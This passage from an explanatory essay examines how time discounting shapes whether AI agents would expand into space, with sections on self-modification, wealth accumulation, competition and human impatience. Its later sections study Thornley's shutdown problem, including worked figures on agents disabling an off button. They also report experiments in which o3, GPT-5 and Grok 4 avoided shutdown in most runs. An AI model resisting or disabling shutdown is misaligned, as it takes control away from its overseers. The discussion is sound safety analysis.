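These objections weaken the inference from the theorems to the claim that most patient agents would settle space. They matter less if we already know that an agent wants something it can get more of with more resources, because then we can weigh the benefits of expansion against its drawbacks directly. Thorstad replies to Bostrom that agents usually have several goals. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people. Caring about others would give an agent less reason to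 leave alone stars that nobody lives near or uses.

### Whether the discount would last

An agent that can rewrite its own program might be able to change its discount factor. A geometric discounter has no reason of its own to become more patient, because it judges the change by its present preferences. For example, an agent with γ = 0.95 refuses the 20-step investment because it values it as a loss of 5.7. Raising its γ to 0.99 would lead it to make the investment, so it would refuse the change unless someone gave it a reward that it presently values at more than 5.7.

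Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. He also lists exceptions, which could apply to an agent's discount rate. An agent might adopt a new goal so that others will trust it to keep a bargain, or because others reward it for changing. For example, an impatient agent could accept a lower discount rate in return for an immediate reward.

An agent that discounts geometrically has no reason to change its own discount factor, but its owners might. If they care about results decades away, they have a reason to modify the agent or replace it with a more patient one.

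A hyperbolic discounter has a reason to change, because it can foresee that its preferences will reverse. An agent that gives a reward t days away the weight 1/(1 + t) would give up as much as 0.34 now to make sure it waits for a reward of 15 in eleven days instead of taking a reward of 10 in ten days.

The complete remedy is to fix today's discount weights to calendar dates. The agent's half-life then grows as time passes. Under Hutter's quadratic discount, for example, it grows from one day at the start to about ten years once ten years have passed.

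This matters for expansion because the fixed weights fall much more slowly than a geometric discount. If resources grow as t², their weighted value at date t is t²/(1 + t), which keeps increasing. An agent that now seems too impatient to send a probe could therefore turn itself into one that places most of its weight on the distant future. To do this, it would need to predict its later choices and be able to bind itself. Otherwise it would keep procrastinating, as Hutter's waiting agent does.

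### How one patient agent could come to own most of the capital

In a population, the most patient agent may matter more than the average one. Ramsey suggested in 1928 that if people discount at different rates, the most patient will end up owning the capital. The economist Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980 for households that cannot borrow against future wages.

Impatient agents spend more of their wealth and invest less. Suppose the value of spending rises with its logarithm, a standard assumption under which extra spending is worth less to richer agents. An investor who lives off capital then spends a share of it each year equal to its discount rate. If two agents start with equal wealth and earn the same return, but one discounts at 1% a year and the other at 5%, the patient agent's wealth grows 4 percentage points faster, whatever the return is. After a century it is about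 55 times as rich as the other and owns 98% of their combined wealth. Even if it started with a millionth of the other's wealth, it would catch up in about 345 years.

Returns usually fall as capital accumulates. In this example, they stop falling at about 1%, where the patient agent just maintains its wealth and the impatient one is still running its wealth down. Even if most agents in a population are too impatient to expand, the resources for expansion could therefore still end up with one that is patient enough.

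This result assumes that owners can keep what they save. If the patient agent faced a 1% chance each year of losing everything to war, theft or confiscation, it would have only about a 3% chance of keeping its wealth for 345 years. The model also leaves out agents that take resources instead of buying them. If the impatient agents hold most of the military power at the start, together they may be able to stop the patient one long before it overtakes them in wealth.

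### When competition rewards speed

Competition rewards acting early when unclaimed territory goes to whoever arrives first. Suppose 1,000 stars are within reach and one agent claims 50 of them every decade. After 200 years none are left, so an agent that spent those two centuries developing better ships gets nothing. A patient agent that foresaw this would also start claiming stars early, and could do so as easily as an impatient one.

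Competition can also select for rapid growth. If a rival doubles its numbers every ten years by copying itself, an agent that spends a century on a single project must multiply its resources about a thousandfold to keep up.

Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes how such competition might shape the settlement of space. Agents that use resources only to copy themselves and claim more territory could gradually outcompete agents that also use them for other things. The successful agents would behave like extremely patient investors who never spend their capital, even if they had no preference about time. This selection could therefore produce expansion without anyone giving an agent a low discount rate.

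Assadi compares this to the spread of farming. Early farmers were sicker and more poorly nourished than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported larger populations, which tended to win fights over land. He argues that a world government, strong coordination between the main powers, or a large military advantage for defenders could stop competition from deciding the future.

A world government, or an agreement among the main powers, could forbid a patient agent to launch probes. A defensive advantage would reduce the pressure on everyone to expand, because agents could keep their own territory without joining the race. But it wouldn't prevent a willing agent from expanding, and it would help a patient one hold any unclaimed stars it reached.

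### Human impatience and space settlement

Humans may never start expanding into space. In *Discounting, Buck-Passing, and Existential Risk Mitigation* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Gottlieb argues that democracies are unlikely to build a space settlement large enough to preserve humanity after a catastrophe on Earth. He means a self-sufficient colony of about a million people, and cites an estimate that a colony on Mars would need at least a century before it could feed that many. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a person's wellbeing 100 years from now counts 0.76% as much as it would today.

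Surveys suggest that many people discount later lives, though the rate depends on how the question is asked. In one study that Gottlieb cites, people would trade 45 lives in 100 years for one life today, a discount rate of about 3.8% a year. Another found ratios of up to 243 to 1 over a similar period. When a researcher instead asked people how many later lives would make two programs equally good, the typical ratio was only 3.2 to 1.

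Gottlieb suspects that people care less about later generations because they seem socially remote, and that time itself may not be the reason. If so, the discount need not keep compounding. People living 1,000 and 2,000 years from now may seem equally distant, whereas a geometric discount of 3.8% a year would give the later group about 10^(−17) times the weight of the earlier one. A rate measured over one century is therefore weak evidence of how much people care about those living thousands of years from now.

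Gottlieb adds that, apart from discounting, each generation has an incentive to leave the cost of a space settlement to the next, even if everyone wants the settlement to exist eventually. An artificial agent that stayed in control for centuries would have no later generation to leave the cost to.

Rivalry can overcome this impatience for a while. NASA's share of US federal spending peaked at 4.4% in 1966 and had fallen to 0.5% by 2018. Gottlieb attributes the peak to competition with the Soviet Union. Beating the Soviets to the Moon offered a reward within a decade, so even people who discounted steeply had a reason to pay for it. Once the US had won, public support for further spending was weak.

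Gottlieb also warns that the exceptions could go badly. A society that learned of an approaching asteroid might rush to build a colony and make serious mistakes. A totalitarian government that wanted to rule for centuries might be patient enough to settle space and very effective at it, but the settlers could suffer greatly. As a remedy, he proposes creating institutions that represent later generations, such as citizens' assemblies devoted solely to that task.

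### Whether impatience makes an agent safer

A patient agent with bad goals can pursue them through plans that last for decades, so making powerful agents impatient may seem safer. For example, a system that wants paperclips as soon as possible, and would rather have one now than 100 in a minute, has no reason to spend years gathering resources and would never send a probe to another star.

An impatient agent may still have reasons to gather resources quickly. If it only just prefers the one paperclip, its half-life is about nine seconds, and a prize of 10^20 paperclips is worth waiting ten minutes for. A system that could take control of other computers or machines within those ten minutes might do so. Impatience limits how long a plan can take, but a faster agent can do more in that time.

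It is also unclear how to build a highly intelligent but impatient agent. Skeptics argue that an agent able to think about the distant future will probably come to care about it, and that a short-sighted training objective won't reliably prevent this. A common reply is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The thesis allows for such an agent, but Bostrom notes that it doesn't imply that giving an agent a chosen goal would be easy in practice. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, agents trained with γ = 0 still learned to invest in later reward. This supports the skeptics' doubt about training, although those agents were very simple.

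The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) proves in *The shutdown problem* that, under certain conditions, agents patient enough to be useful will make sacrifices now to influence whether someone presses their shutdown button later. More patient agents will sacrifice more, so there is a trade-off between patience and the ability to switch an agent off.

For example, an agent might earn a reward of 1 per step and expect someone to shut it down in 50 steps. Disabling the off button would let it continue forever, and the extra reward is worth γ^50/(1 − γ) to it now. The most reward it would give up to disable the button is therefore about 0.05 at γ = 0.9, 1.5 at γ = 0.95, 60 at γ = 0.99 and 950 at γ = 0.999. The least patient of these agents would be the easiest to switch off, but it would also refuse the 20-step investment and many other useful long tasks.

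If the four agents lose nothing by disabling the button, all of them would do it. Another of Thornley's theorems covers this kind of case. However patient an agent is, it will try to prevent the shutdown if it prefers to keep running and cares only about the outcome. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that objects to the tampering itself, and Thorstad, in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), notes that some natural responses to Thornley rely on this exception.

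Experiments with language models show that resistance to shutdown doesn't require a distant goal. Thorstad describes a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and answered further problems in 88% to 95% of runs, although they had nothing to gain except finishing the list. Telling the models to comply reduced the rate to 2% or less for o3 and GPT-5 but only to 72% for Grok 4. The models may have misunderstood which instruction took priority, since researchers at Google DeepMind found that clearer instructions eliminated the behavior in three leading models.

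Impatience can even make some harms more likely, because the agent gives little weight to damage that comes later. If an agent halves the value of an outcome for each day of delay, a loss of one million points in 30 days counts as less than 0.001 points today, so the agent would cause that loss to gain a single point now. It would also use up a fishery or a company's savings if most of the damage came after the first few weeks.

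Threats of later punishment do little to deter the agent, for the same reason. A penalty of 1,000 that arrives after 30 days has a present weight of less than a millionth, so the prospect of an investigation next month would hardly affect what the agent does today. Anyone relying on penalties to control the agent would have to detect the harm and respond within days.
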